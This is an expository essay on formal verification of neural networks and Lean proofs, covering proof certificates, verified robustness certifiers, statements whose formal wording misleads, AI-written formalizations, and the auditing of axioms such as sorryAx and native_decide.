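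The little network is enough to show the idea. Take the claim that y > 0.75 in the wider region, and suppose it were false, so that some input gives y ≤ 0.75. The first ReLU's input is always positive there. If x1 ≥ x2, the network's equations are

h1 − x1 − x2 = 0
h2 − x1 + x2 = 0
y − h1 + h2 = 0

Multiplying the three equations by 1, −1 and 1 and adding them gives y − 2 · x2 = 0. But y is at most 0.75 and x2 is at least 0.4, so y − 2 · x2 is at most −0.05, which is a contradiction. If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and the second equation no longer applies. The multipliers 1, 0 and 1 then give y − x1 − x2 = 0, but the left-hand side is at most 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, which is again a contradiction.

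The certificate consists of the split and the two lists of multipliers. For a larger network it is a tree, with a split at each fork and a list of multipliers at each leaf. By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a case has no solution. Finding the tree may take a long search, but checking it takes only multiplication, addition and comparison.

Isac and colleagues gave Marabou this ability in 2022, but their checker was written in ordinary C++ and could have bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. They proved the checker sound, meaning that if it accepts a tree, the verification problem has no solution and so the network has no counterexample.

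The proof first shows that multipliers that produce a negative number at the end of a branch rule out every solution there. This is the easy direction of the Farkas lemma, the only direction the checker needs. The proof then shows that at a fork, every solution of the original problem satisfies at least one of the two smaller problems. The full theorem follows by induction on the tree. The checker also confirms that each split belongs to a ReLU in the problem it was given, because a tree for a different network would not prove the result for this one.

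Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 276 problems about a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and 180 problems about a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. It accepted every certificate. Marabou took an average of 5.4 seconds to solve each collision-avoidance problem and 5.6 seconds to solve each robot problem, while Imandra took 24.6 and 26.7 seconds to check the answers. The C++ checker took only 0.003 and 0.03 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference between the checkers mainly to Imandra's exact fractions, which avoid rounding, and to their own use of simple lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow.

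They also had to switch off some of the shortcuts that Marabou uses to tighten bounds, because they had not yet proved that the checker handles them correctly. They consider these shortcuts essential for larger networks. The theorem covers only the equations and bounds in Marabou's problem, and nobody has proved that the network and property are translated into these correctly. The method is also limited to functions made of straight pieces, like ReLU, because Marabou does not produce proofs for the approximations that smooth functions need.

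TorchLean can use the bounds from the outside program as the certificate. George and colleagues use the same Lean definition of the network to check the bounds and to run the network, which removes one of the translations.

Certificates help only with verifiers that can produce them, as Zhou and colleagues note. For other tools, tests with planted counterexamples are still useful.

### A certifier that is itself proved correct

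The other remedy is to prove the program correct once, so that no answer needs a certificate. This would be nearly hopeless for a verifier as large as Marabou, but some methods of proving robustness are simple enough to verify this way. Tobler and colleagues chose one in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), where they also exposed the problem with tied outputs in Leino and colleagues' program.

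The method uses a number L that limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the check as

f_c(x) − f_i(x) > L_i · ε for every other class i

where c is the predicted class and ε is a Euclidean distance. If the gap is larger than the most it could shrink over that distance, the prediction cannot change.

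Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices gives a safe value for L. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU adds no factor because it never increases distances. In the little network, the first and last layers can each stretch a vector by √2, so L = 2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 the output is 1, which exceeds 0.5 by 0.5, so the check proves y > 0.5 at every distance below 0.25. This covers the original region, whose corners are 0.141 away. The corners of the wider region are 0.51 away, so the check cannot prove this for the whole region, although y never falls below 0.8 there. A single L has to cover movement in every direction, including x2, to which this network is most sensitive.

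If a program underestimates L, it can certify a distance that is too large. With 1.9 instead of 2, it would certify the little network at a distance of 0.26, because 1.9 · 0.26 is less than 0.5. But moving x2 from 0.5 to 0.245, a change of only 0.255, brings y down to 0.49. Power iteration, the usual way to compute spectral norms, can cause this error because it approaches the true value from below. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches it from above, and ran it in exact fractions.

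The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language in which programs include specifications. An automatic solver checks that the program meets its specification, so the trusted base includes a large solver instead of a small proof kernel. The specification is that an input certified at distance ε is robust at that distance. This guarantee applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, and Murray has found false certificates for networks that round their arithmetic.

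Once the certifier has computed the L values, checking an input takes milliseconds, so it can process a whole test set. Computing the L values is the slow step, and Murray describes the exact version as prohibitively slow for larger networks. The approach also needs networks trained to keep L small, and it covers only robustness. However, one proof covers every network and input the certifier will ever process, whereas Marabou's certificates must be checked one by one.

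### Accuracy proofs that use a network's mechanism

Robustness proofs cover the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, while a proven lower bound on accuracy means that the network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Running the network on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy, barring arithmetic errors, but there are usually too many inputs.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They trained small transformers to read a few numbers and return the largest. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 17 million possible inputs, which a computer can check one by one, but ten numbers give about 10^18, which is too many to check this way.

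The transformers had learned to attend more to larger numbers and to copy whatever they attended to. A proof can use that description by bounding how much attention the largest number gets compared with the others, and how strongly the copying step then favours the right answer. It only has to consider a few numbers at a time, such as the largest, the last and one other, so there are 64³, or about 262,000, combinations to check, however long the input is. The shortcut for the little network was similar, because knowing that y = 2 · x2 made a calculation with ranges unnecessary.

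Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained transformers. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it, and its tightness by how close the proved bound on accuracy came to the true accuracy. Checking every input gives the longest proof and a perfectly tight bound. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but less so when they used a more faithful description of the network's mechanism.

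The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the description did not explain. When Gross and colleagues subtracted the part they understood, the remaining numbers looked like noise. The errors these numbers introduce mostly cancel when the network runs, but a short proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and the worst cases add up from step to step. This is a serious problem for larger networks, which have more steps and which people understand less well.

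In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to networks that combine pairs of permutations of five objects. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of these networks had not led to any useful bound, so the attempt at a proof also showed that those explanations were incomplete.

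In both projects, the researchers argued on paper that a certain calculation always gives a valid lower bound on accuracy. An ordinary program then ran the calculation on the trained weights, and no proof kernel checked the resulting bounds.

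## Whether the formal statement says what people take it to say

A proof kernel isn't given the purpose of a formal statement, so it accepts a valid proof even when the theorem is useless for that purpose.

The small network's theorem holds for every x1 between 0.9 and 1.1 and every x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 is outside that range. Its sum is 0 and its difference is 2, so h1 = 0, h2 = 2 and the output is −2. If the machine should brake for that input, it won't, and the theorem will still be true. Lean would accept the theorem even if an engineer named it "brakes_when_needed", because Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

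### How a true theorem can mislead

With two inputs, a reader can draw the region and see how much lies outside it, but this is harder with images. For example, a proof about a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1, might cover every change of at most 0.02 per pixel. Moving the digit one pixel to the right changes some pixels at the edges of its strokes from black to white. Those pixels change by 1, which is fifty times the limit, so the proof does not cover the moved digit.

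A theorem can also be about the wrong object. Suppose the person who enters the small network into Lean types y = h1 + h2 instead of y = h1 − h2. In the original region this sum equals 2 · x1, which is at least 1.8, so the theorem still holds. But it now describes a network that nobody uses. *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, gives short Lean files with this kind of flaw. One proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only element is 0, another proves it with a redefined plus sign, and a third proves that 1 is prime under a faulty definition. All three passed every automated check, including a second, independently written proof checker, so only a person who reads the definitions will catch the flaws.

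Lean's default values can also mislead readers. A function in Lean has to return something for every input of its type, so division by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 gives 0, and 2 − 3 gives 0 in the natural numbers. If someone defines a network's error rate as its mistakes divided by the number of test images, a network tested on no images has an error rate of 0. Mathlib also sets the least upper bound of a set of real numbers to 0 when the set has no upper bound. The small network's outputs have no upper bound, since y = 2 · x2 whenever x1 and x2 are equal and positive. Lean will therefore accept a proof that the least upper bound of its outputs is at most 0.01, which a reader could mistake for a proof that no output exceeds 0.01.

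If nothing satisfies a theorem's hypotheses, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and mathematicians call it vacuous. The misstated Fermat theorem in Xena's post is fairly harmless because it is false, so nobody can prove it. But if its author had tried to exclude zero and typed a < 0 instead of a > 0, the theorem would be true, because no natural number is negative. It would have a very short proof, and it could still be called Fermat's Last Theorem.

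Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a less obvious case in CombiBench, a set of problems for testing AI provers. The formal statement was meant to define N as the smallest period of a repeating sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But this included 0, and it is easy to prove in Lean that every sequence has period 0. The hypotheses contradicted each other, so a prover could get credit without doing any combinatorics.

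Some theorems are true and about the right object but prove much less than their names suggest. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists twenty of its own entries that fall short of the textbook theorems they are named after. In eleven of them, the definition of the object already includes the textbook conclusion, so the proof only extracts it from the definition. Something similar can happen when authors remove an axiom by putting its content into a definition.

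### Properties that nobody can write down yet

All of these mistakes are fixable if somebody notices them. But for other properties, nobody knows what the correct formal statement would be.

The aircraft networks receive quantities such as distances, angles and speeds, so a few inequalities can express "directly ahead and approaching". A camera delivers only pixel values. One would like to prove

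∀x: StopSign(x) ⇒ f(x) = "stop sign"

but nobody has a definition of StopSign that covers every image of a stop sign, in fog, at an angle or half behind a branch, and excludes everything else. One could use a second classifier as the definition, but then the theorem would only establish that two classifiers agree, and they may share mistakes. One could define the images as everything that a graphics program can draw from a model of a sign, which gives a precise set, but real photographs contain dirt, reflections and sensor faults that the program leaves out. A third option is to count an image as a stop sign if most people would call it one. This is close to what engineers mean, but Lean has no formal description of people, so a proof can't use it.

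"Honest answer" is even harder to define formally. A definition would have to settle what each possible answer from a language model means and what the model believes, if it believes anything. A simpler property can be substituted, such as that every quotation in an answer appears in a given document, but an answer can quote accurately and still deceive by leaving out the sentence that follows the quotation. Defining safety for a whole AI system raises the same problem on a larger scale.

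### Robustness as a substitute

For image classifiers, the usual substitute is robustness around known examples. A clear photograph of a stop sign is still a photograph of a stop sign if each colour value changes by 2 steps out of 255, so a network that gets the changed picture wrong has made a real mistake under any sensible definition of a stop sign. Engineers need only a labelled example and a number ε to state robustness, so they can state it for any classifier and compare the results. Robustness also rules out attacks that rely on tiny, carefully chosen changes, which random testing is likely to miss.

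The main argument against this reading is that correct perception requires far more than robustness. The next photograph the camera takes will almost certainly lie outside every region covered by a proof, as the digit moved by one pixel does. A network that always answers "stop sign" is perfectly robust around every photograph of a stop sign. It is wrong only on photographs of other things, and even there it would count as robust under a definition that requires only an unchanged prediction.

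Making the regions larger does not solve this. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every pixel of every image is within 0.5 of mid-grey. At ε = 0.5, the regions around a stop sign and a speed limit sign both contain the uniform grey image, and no classifier can give it both labels. At much smaller values of ε, some regions will already contain images that people would label differently or not at all. Proofs about rotations, shifts or changes in brightness can cover larger changes of a useful kind, but somebody has to think of each kind first.

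A network that fails a robustness check near clear examples has a demonstrated defect, but one that passes may still be bad at recognising stop signs. Accuracy on new photographs is better evidence of how well it recognises them, even though it comes with no proof.

### AI-written statements in 2026

People who wrote formal proofs by hand worked with their definitions for months and had many chances to notice a mistake. They lose most of those chances when AI writes the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and is about five times as long as all of Mathlib.

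In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 of these whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that it did.

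Even when the code states the right theorem, confirming that it does can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the statement means, and the post's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition of one group would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence for a statement that errors tend to make easier to prove.

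*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean are faithful. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations by an agent using GPT-5.2, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejections were real translation errors. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly judging its own translations.

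Translating one textbook statement faithfully, when Mathlib already has the definitions, is easier than translating a whole field. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of them. A Lean user, Jack McCarthy, looked through that book's statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Formalizing theorems about neural networks is in some ways closer to translating a whole textbook, since their authors usually have to define the layers and networks themselves.

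### The Navier–Stokes translation

McCarthy's remark appears in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), which is mainly about a more successful proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published, both as a paper and in Lean, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean version and found that they differ.

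In one step, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest Lean theorems use m + 5, so they are weaker. In another step, which bounds the effect of pressure, the Lean version derives a different formula by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI that revises its proof until Lean accepts it will repair or replace arguments, so Lean's acceptance gives no information about whether the original written proof was right.

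None of this affects the Lean theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the result, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The weaker estimate leaves no gap in the Lean proof, because Lean has checked every later step that uses it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that the solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The text has not been machine-checked, so a mathematician who takes the estimate with m + 4 derivatives from the paper and uses it elsewhere has to check it by hand.

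Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible in general. A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, set r = 1/(n + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, n does not exist, so r is undefined and the remark refers to nothing. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so r becomes 1 and Lean accepts the remark. No program can determine for every such equation whether n exists, so no program can refuse to translate in exactly the cases where it should.

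The mathematics is right, but it only rules out a translator that succeeds on every conceivable text. Human translators can't decide all these cases either. A careful translator could also add the existence of n as a hypothesis, so that anyone applying the theorem has to prove it. The practical danger is that a translator uses the default value without telling anyone.

### Checking the statement

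The most direct remedy is for a person to read the statement and every definition it uses. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, point out that learning to do this takes much less time than learning to write Lean proofs. They trained their colleagues with a game in which players have to distinguish an AI's correct translation from one with a subtle error. For *M2F* (2026), a system for translating mathematical texts, a human expert compares each statement with its source. AI reviewers only sort cases, because they can make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the statement. Reading works well for one page of definitions but is much less reliable for 5,600 lines.

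Readers who don't trust their own reading of a formal statement can use sanity lemmas, which are small extra theorems that should be true if the definitions are right. For the small network, one could prove that the point (1, 0.5) satisfies the hypotheses, which shows that the theorem isn't vacuous. One could also prove that the output there is 1. The version with the mistyped plus sign outputs 2, so trying to prove this second lemma would expose the mistake.

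People often skip this step. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with Lean proofs, acknowledges that nobody has formally constructed an example to which its theorems apply. According to the paper, an AI agent instead spent several hours trying to refute the published results that the theorems assume, or to prove something implausibly strong from them.

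Software can run some checks on every statement. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with "false" and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the hypotheses contradict each other. The tool also drops hypotheses one at a time and looks for a proof or a counterexample. The theorem about the small network fails without the condition x2 ≥ 0.4, because (1, −1) is then a counterexample. It remains true without the two upper limits, so it holds for all x1 ≥ 0.9 and x2 ≥ 0.4, a far larger region than the original box.

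In a test on 1,527 labelled statements, 88 to 96% of those the tool flagged were unfaithful. But an unfaithful statement can also be true and have consistent hypotheses, yet be about something other than what was intended. No search for contradictions will reveal that mismatch.

Another method is to have an AI translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case where this failed, on a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The back-translation passed as faithful, and only a later review of the proof revealed that the hypotheses contradicted each other.

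Independent restatement avoids relying on one person's wording. Two people, or two AI systems, write the formal statement separately from the same requirements, and then somebody proves in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Both may still misunderstand the requirements in the same way. A proof of equivalence may also fail to show that the statements mean the same thing, because any two theorems are equivalent once each has a proof. Lean can prove "there are infinitely many odd numbers" from "there are infinitely many primes" without using the second statement. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore inspects the proof of equivalence and rejects it unless every part makes real use of the other statement.

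A simpler arrangement is for one party to fix the statement before another looks for the proof. With Comparator, a Lean program that judges proofs, the first party writes a file with blanks and the second fills them in. In an example from the slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the blanks are for a number called "large" and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution uses 38. The prover can't change the question, but whoever writes the file still has to specify everything they want.

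A careful review can also go out of date. Che and colleagues give the example of a function that forces a number into an interval, and a later edit that swaps its two steps. The two versions agree on every ordinary interval but differ when the lower end is above the upper end. All the old proofs still pass, and two of the five theorems whose meaning depends on the function never mention it by name. Their tool records every definition a reviewed statement depends on and sends the statement back to the reviewer when one changes. Reviewers can also lock a statement, and in 344 runs with an AI agent editing the code, no change to a locked statement got through.

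## Axioms: what a proof assumes without proving

Even when the formal statement is exactly what everyone wanted, its proof may be worthless if it rests on a false axiom.

Anyone can add an axiom in Lean by writing the word "axiom", a name and a statement. Later proofs can then cite the name as if the statement had been proved. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual gives the worst case, in which someone adds an axiom that "false" holds and Lean then accepts a one-line proof that 2 = 5. Lean can't prevent this in general, because no program can determine for every set of axioms whether they contradict each other.

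In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`.

### Lean's three standard axioms

Most published Lean proofs use some or all of the same three axioms. One is propositional extensionality, or propext, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other:

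(a ↔ b) → a = b

With propext, a proof can replace "x1 ≥ x2" by "x1 − x2 ≥ 0" anywhere, even deep inside a longer formula.

Lean can build a new type by grouping the elements of an existing one, and the axiom Quot.sound makes the members of a group equal in the new type. The *Axioms and Computation* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* uses this axiom to turn ordered pairs into unordered ones, so that {a, b} = {b, a}.

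Classical.choice takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element of that type, without giving a method for finding one. For example, given a proof that a function reaches its maximum, a definition can use Classical.choice to name a point where it does.

Together these axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every statement p is either true or false. The proof uses two sets of truth values:

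U = {x : x = true, or p holds}
V = {x : x = false, or p holds}

U contains true and V contains false, so choice gives an element u of U and an element v of V. Either p holds, or u = true and v = false, in which case u ≠ v. If p holds, U and V have the same elements, so they are equal by propext and Quot.sound, and choice gives the same element for both. So if u ≠ v, p is false.

Nearly every proof about real numbers uses all three axioms. Mathlib builds each real number from sequences of fractions that close in on it. Many sequences close in on the same number, and Quot.sound makes 0.999… equal to 1.000…. Notes by Lean Forward, a research project on Lean, list the real numbers among the types that Lean users construct this way.

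ReLU needs excluded middle, because its definition requires each input to be either positive or not. No program can determine which is true for every real number, since a number that starts 0.000… may have a 1 much later. Mathlib's derivative uses choice directly, to pick a function's derivative at a point if the derivative exists.

*Axioms* describes the three axioms as known to be consistent. More precisely, if they led to a contradiction, so would ordinary set theory extended with some very large infinite sets, and few mathematicians expect that.

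### What "axiom-free" means

Strictly, a theorem is axiom-free if Lean's `#print axioms` command lists no axioms for it. Lean can prove 1 + 1 = 2 without axioms by calculating both sides.

More often, people who claim zero axioms mean that a theorem uses none besides the standard three. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, for its L4YAML project, promises zero axioms "beyond Lean's built-in foundations" and then names the three. Koonce's phrase "zero project axioms" makes the same claim more clearly. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who want to announce a proof, counts a proof as incomplete if it uses any axiom outside the three.

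A theorem about a network with real-number weights can rarely be axiom-free in the strict sense. This matters to people who reject the axiom of choice or want to extract a program from a proof. For everyone else, the useful sense is the loose one, which allows the standard axioms, because doubts about those axioms would apply equally to most of modern mathematics.

### Unfinished proofs and compiled calculations

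People working on a long proof in Lean write "sorry" wherever a step is missing, so they can work on the rest of the proof first. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove any statement, and prints a warning.

A theorem can look finished while depending on an unfinished one. The usual editor puts two blue check marks next to a proved theorem, but the Lean Language Reference warns that they appear even if the theorem depends on another that still contains a `sorry`. The theorem's axiom list shows the gap, because it includes `sorryAx` whenever the theorem relies on it, directly or indirectly.

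Compiled calculations also add axioms. Lean can prove some statements by calculation, such as that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Normally the proof kernel does the calculation from the definitions, which is reliable but slow. The tactic native_decide instead compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the result. This could save a lot of time when checking a certificate for a large network, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base.

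Using native_decide also means trusting every replacement that somebody has given the compiler. Lean's libraries use these to swap some functions for faster versions, and an error in a replacement can produce a proof of a false statement. Suppose that f(n) = 0 by definition, but someone has told the compiler to use a program that returns 1. Then native_decide proves f(0) = 1, ordinary calculation proves f(0) = 0, and together they prove 0 = 1. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that anyone who accepts such proofs is trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler. The Lean Language Reference describes specific uses inside well-reviewed tactics as generally trustworthy, but warns that general use can create invalid proofs.

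Lean changed how it records these calculations in 2026. Until version 4.28, they all appeared under the same general names, such as Lean.trustCompiler, so the list did not show which calculations a proof relied on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0-rc1* (2026), each compiled calculation now adds its own axiom asserting the calculation's result. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, gives bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5 as an example of the new names and says users can click on one to find the tactic that added it. An audit that only searches for the old names will now miss these axioms, but one that rejects every axiom outside the standard three works with any version.

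Different proofs of the same statement may use different axioms. Colboubrani (2025) proved 1 + 1 = 2 with native_decide, and Lean listed a compiler axiom, although the statement can be proved without any axioms. People who don't want to trust the compiler can therefore look for another proof, and some Lean users have AI agents do this.

### An axiom about ReLU that proves everything

Axioms that authors add themselves are riskier than the standard ones, because far fewer people have examined them. Someone formalizing a neural network might want ReLU to have a slope at zero. Training software uses 0 there, so it is tempting to write

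axiom relu_slope : HasDerivAt relu 0 0

which means that ReLU has derivative 0 at the point 0. By Mathlib's definition, this requires (ReLU(h) − ReLU(0)) / h to approach 0 as h approaches 0 from either side. But for every positive h the fraction is h / h = 1. A limit can have only one value, so 0 = 1.

Anyone who uses the axiom can prove any statement, including ones unrelated to ReLU or neural networks. If 0 = 1, then every real number r satisfies r = r · 1 = r · 0 = 0, so all real numbers are equal. The small network's output for x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 is −2, but Lean would now accept both a proof that this output is above 0.5 and a proof that it is not.

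Adding the similar statement "deriv relu 0 = 0" as an axiom would be harmless because it is already a theorem. Mathlib's function deriv returns 0 by default where no derivative exists. A reader could easily confuse this statement with the false axiom, under which ReLU does have a derivative at zero.

Even with Mathlib's default value of 0 for missing derivatives, it is inconsistent to add an axiom that the usual backward rule for a whole ReLU layer always agrees with Mathlib's derivative. For a layer with two inputs, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the rule gives the output y2 a slope of 1 with respect to x2, because x2 is positive. But the layer as a whole has no derivative at this point, so Mathlib sets all of its slopes to 0, and the axiom again implies 0 = 1.

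Axioms can also contradict each other without any help from Mathlib. Suppose someone leaves the derivative undefined and assumes only that it obeys these rules:

- The derivative of t is 1.
- The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives.
- The chain rule holds.
- The derivative of ReLU at 0 is 0.

The function ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t everywhere, so its derivative at 0 should be 1. But the other rules give 0 for each term, and so 0 for the difference. Training software that follows these rules returns 0, which is the wrong gradient.

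Textbooks avoid the contradiction by requiring each function in the difference and chain rules to be differentiable at the point in question. Lean accepts the rules as axioms even if the author forgets this condition. If the author instead tries to prove them from Mathlib's definition, the proofs will fail unless the condition is included.

*Axioms* gives another example of a plausible principle that fails in Lean. In some programming languages, a function that works on lists of every type cannot inspect the elements, so applying it before or after changing each element in some fixed way gives the same result. In Lean this principle contradicts excluded middle, which lets us define a function that empties lists of natural numbers and leaves all other lists alone. If a list has one element that is not a natural number, and we change that element to 42, applying the function after the change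 gives an empty list, while applying it before gives a list containing 42.

Numerical tests are unlikely to catch a mistake like the one about ReLU. The usual test compares a claimed derivative with

(f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε

for a small ε. Random inputs almost never land close enough to zero to matter, so the false ReLU axiom would pass. At exactly zero, the formula gives ε / 2ε = 0.5, which matches neither the slope on the left nor the slope on the right.

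### Hypotheses are visible in the theorem

An author who needs an unproved statement A can also make it a hypothesis, so that the theorem reads "if A, then the network is safe". Anyone who applies the theorem must then prove A. If A is false, nobody can prove it, so the theorem is useless but cannot lead to a false conclusion.

If A is an axiom instead of a hypothesis, the theorem states only that "the network is safe". A is also missing from the statement of any later theorem that uses this one, so readers won't learn about it unless they print the axioms. If A is a hypothesis, anyone who uses the theorem to prove another has to either prove A or include it in the new statement.

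The command #print axioms does not list a theorem's hypotheses. Lean can prove "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4" without any axioms, because the implication as a whole is true. Authors can therefore get a clean axiom list by turning all their axioms into hypotheses, without proving anything new. This is still an improvement, because anyone who reads the theorem can see what it assumes. Koonce treats rounding this way, using a hypothesis that limits the error of each rounded operation.

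### How Koonce removed 30 axioms

The code for Koonce's book, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, had 30 project axioms in April 2026 and none by June. The book's appendix *Axioms at a glance*, written before the change, sorts the axioms into three groups.

Eight of the axioms were rules of calculus, such as the chain rule and the product rule. The code stated them for its own partial-derivative function, pdiv, without connecting it to Mathlib's derivative. The later version of *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* defines pdiv through Mathlib's derivative. The calculus rules could then become theorems, because Mathlib already has proofs of the corresponding facts.

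About eleven axioms gave the derivatives of particular operations, such as ReLU, softmax and layer normalization. Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4's *On Verification* explains how Koonce proved the ReLU axiom. If no input is zero at a point, every input keeps its sign in a small region around that point. There, ReLU is the same as a linear function that keeps the positive inputs and sets the negative ones to zero. Functions that agree near a point have the same derivative there, and the linear function's derivative is easy to compute. The argument fails if an input is zero, so the theorem assumes that none is.

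Each of the remaining eleven or so axioms asserted that an entire layer, such as convolution or multi-head attention, has a correct backward function. The layers were opaque, meaning that proofs could not use their definitions, so the proofs did not connect the name "conv2d" to the formula for convolution. The only evidence for these axioms was a script that checked the gradients numerically.

To remove these axioms, Koonce had to prove facts about the layers' formulas. A convolution computes each output by multiplying input values by weights and summing the products over the input's channels and the rows and columns of a small window. Koonce differentiated this triple sum term by term with respect to an input value and showed that only the terms containing that value remain.

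Multi-head attention runs several attention steps, called heads, side by side on separate columns of a matrix. Koonce already had a proof for one head. A new theorem about functions that act on each block of columns separately extended that proof to any number of heads.

The Vision Transformer's first layer, which turns patches of an image into lists of numbers, needed a concrete definition before the proof. Koonce defined it as a convolution that moves in larger steps, followed by the addition of an extra entry for the classification and numbers that encode each patch's position. The proof rearranges this into an ordinary convolution.

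The last four axioms were the ReLU derivative and the claims that ReLU, max pooling and a complete network of linear layers and ReLUs have correct backward functions. Koonce proved the ReLU derivative as described above, but removed the other three by defining each backward function as the sum it is supposed to equal. Lean then accepts the proof "rfl", which means both sides are equal by definition.

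The same definition works for any function, even one with no derivative anywhere, so these three theorems contain no information about ReLU, max pooling or the network. Mathlib's derivative is not computable, so the definition can't run as a program, and the generated training code uses the standard rules instead.

Three separate theorems contain the actual content, with the usual conditions on zero inputs and ties. *On Verification* notes that these have real proofs instead of "rfl". Koonce included all three among the 49 theorems that Comparator, the program for judging Lean proofs, rechecked with only the standard axioms permitted. But the axiom count alone can't show that Koonce proved one of the last four axioms and replaced the other three with definitions.

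### What an axiom count shows

If a theorem depends only on standard axioms, its proof has no gaps marked by `sorry`, no compiled calculations and no unproved claims added by the author. If the proof kernel also works, the theorem follows from its definitions and the ordinary rules of mathematics. Checking the axioms is valuable when the author is unknown or is an AI. For example, *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* lists Koonce and the AI coding tool Claude Code as joint authors of the book's software. A reader who trusts neither can still print the axioms that each theorem depends on.

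The number of extra axioms means little on its own, so somebody has to read what they state. Joining 30 axioms with "and" turns them into one, and a single false axiom is worse than 30 true ones. Certigrad assumed standard facts about real numbers and integration, which are much less worrying than a single new claim about ReLU at zero.

A clean list of axioms also doesn't show whether anything satisfies the theorem's hypotheses, or how much the theorem proves. *LeanVerifier*, a research preview of a tool for checking classifiers, audits axioms and has a separate error code for a failed audit. However, it supports only two-class classifiers with a linear score, Σ_j w_j · x_j + b, and no neural networks. Changing every input by at most ε changes this score by at most ε · Σ_j |w_j|. The tool's entire theorem is that the score's sign can't change if the score is further from zero than this bound.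 The theorem is correct, but it covers far less than someone might expect from the tool's name.

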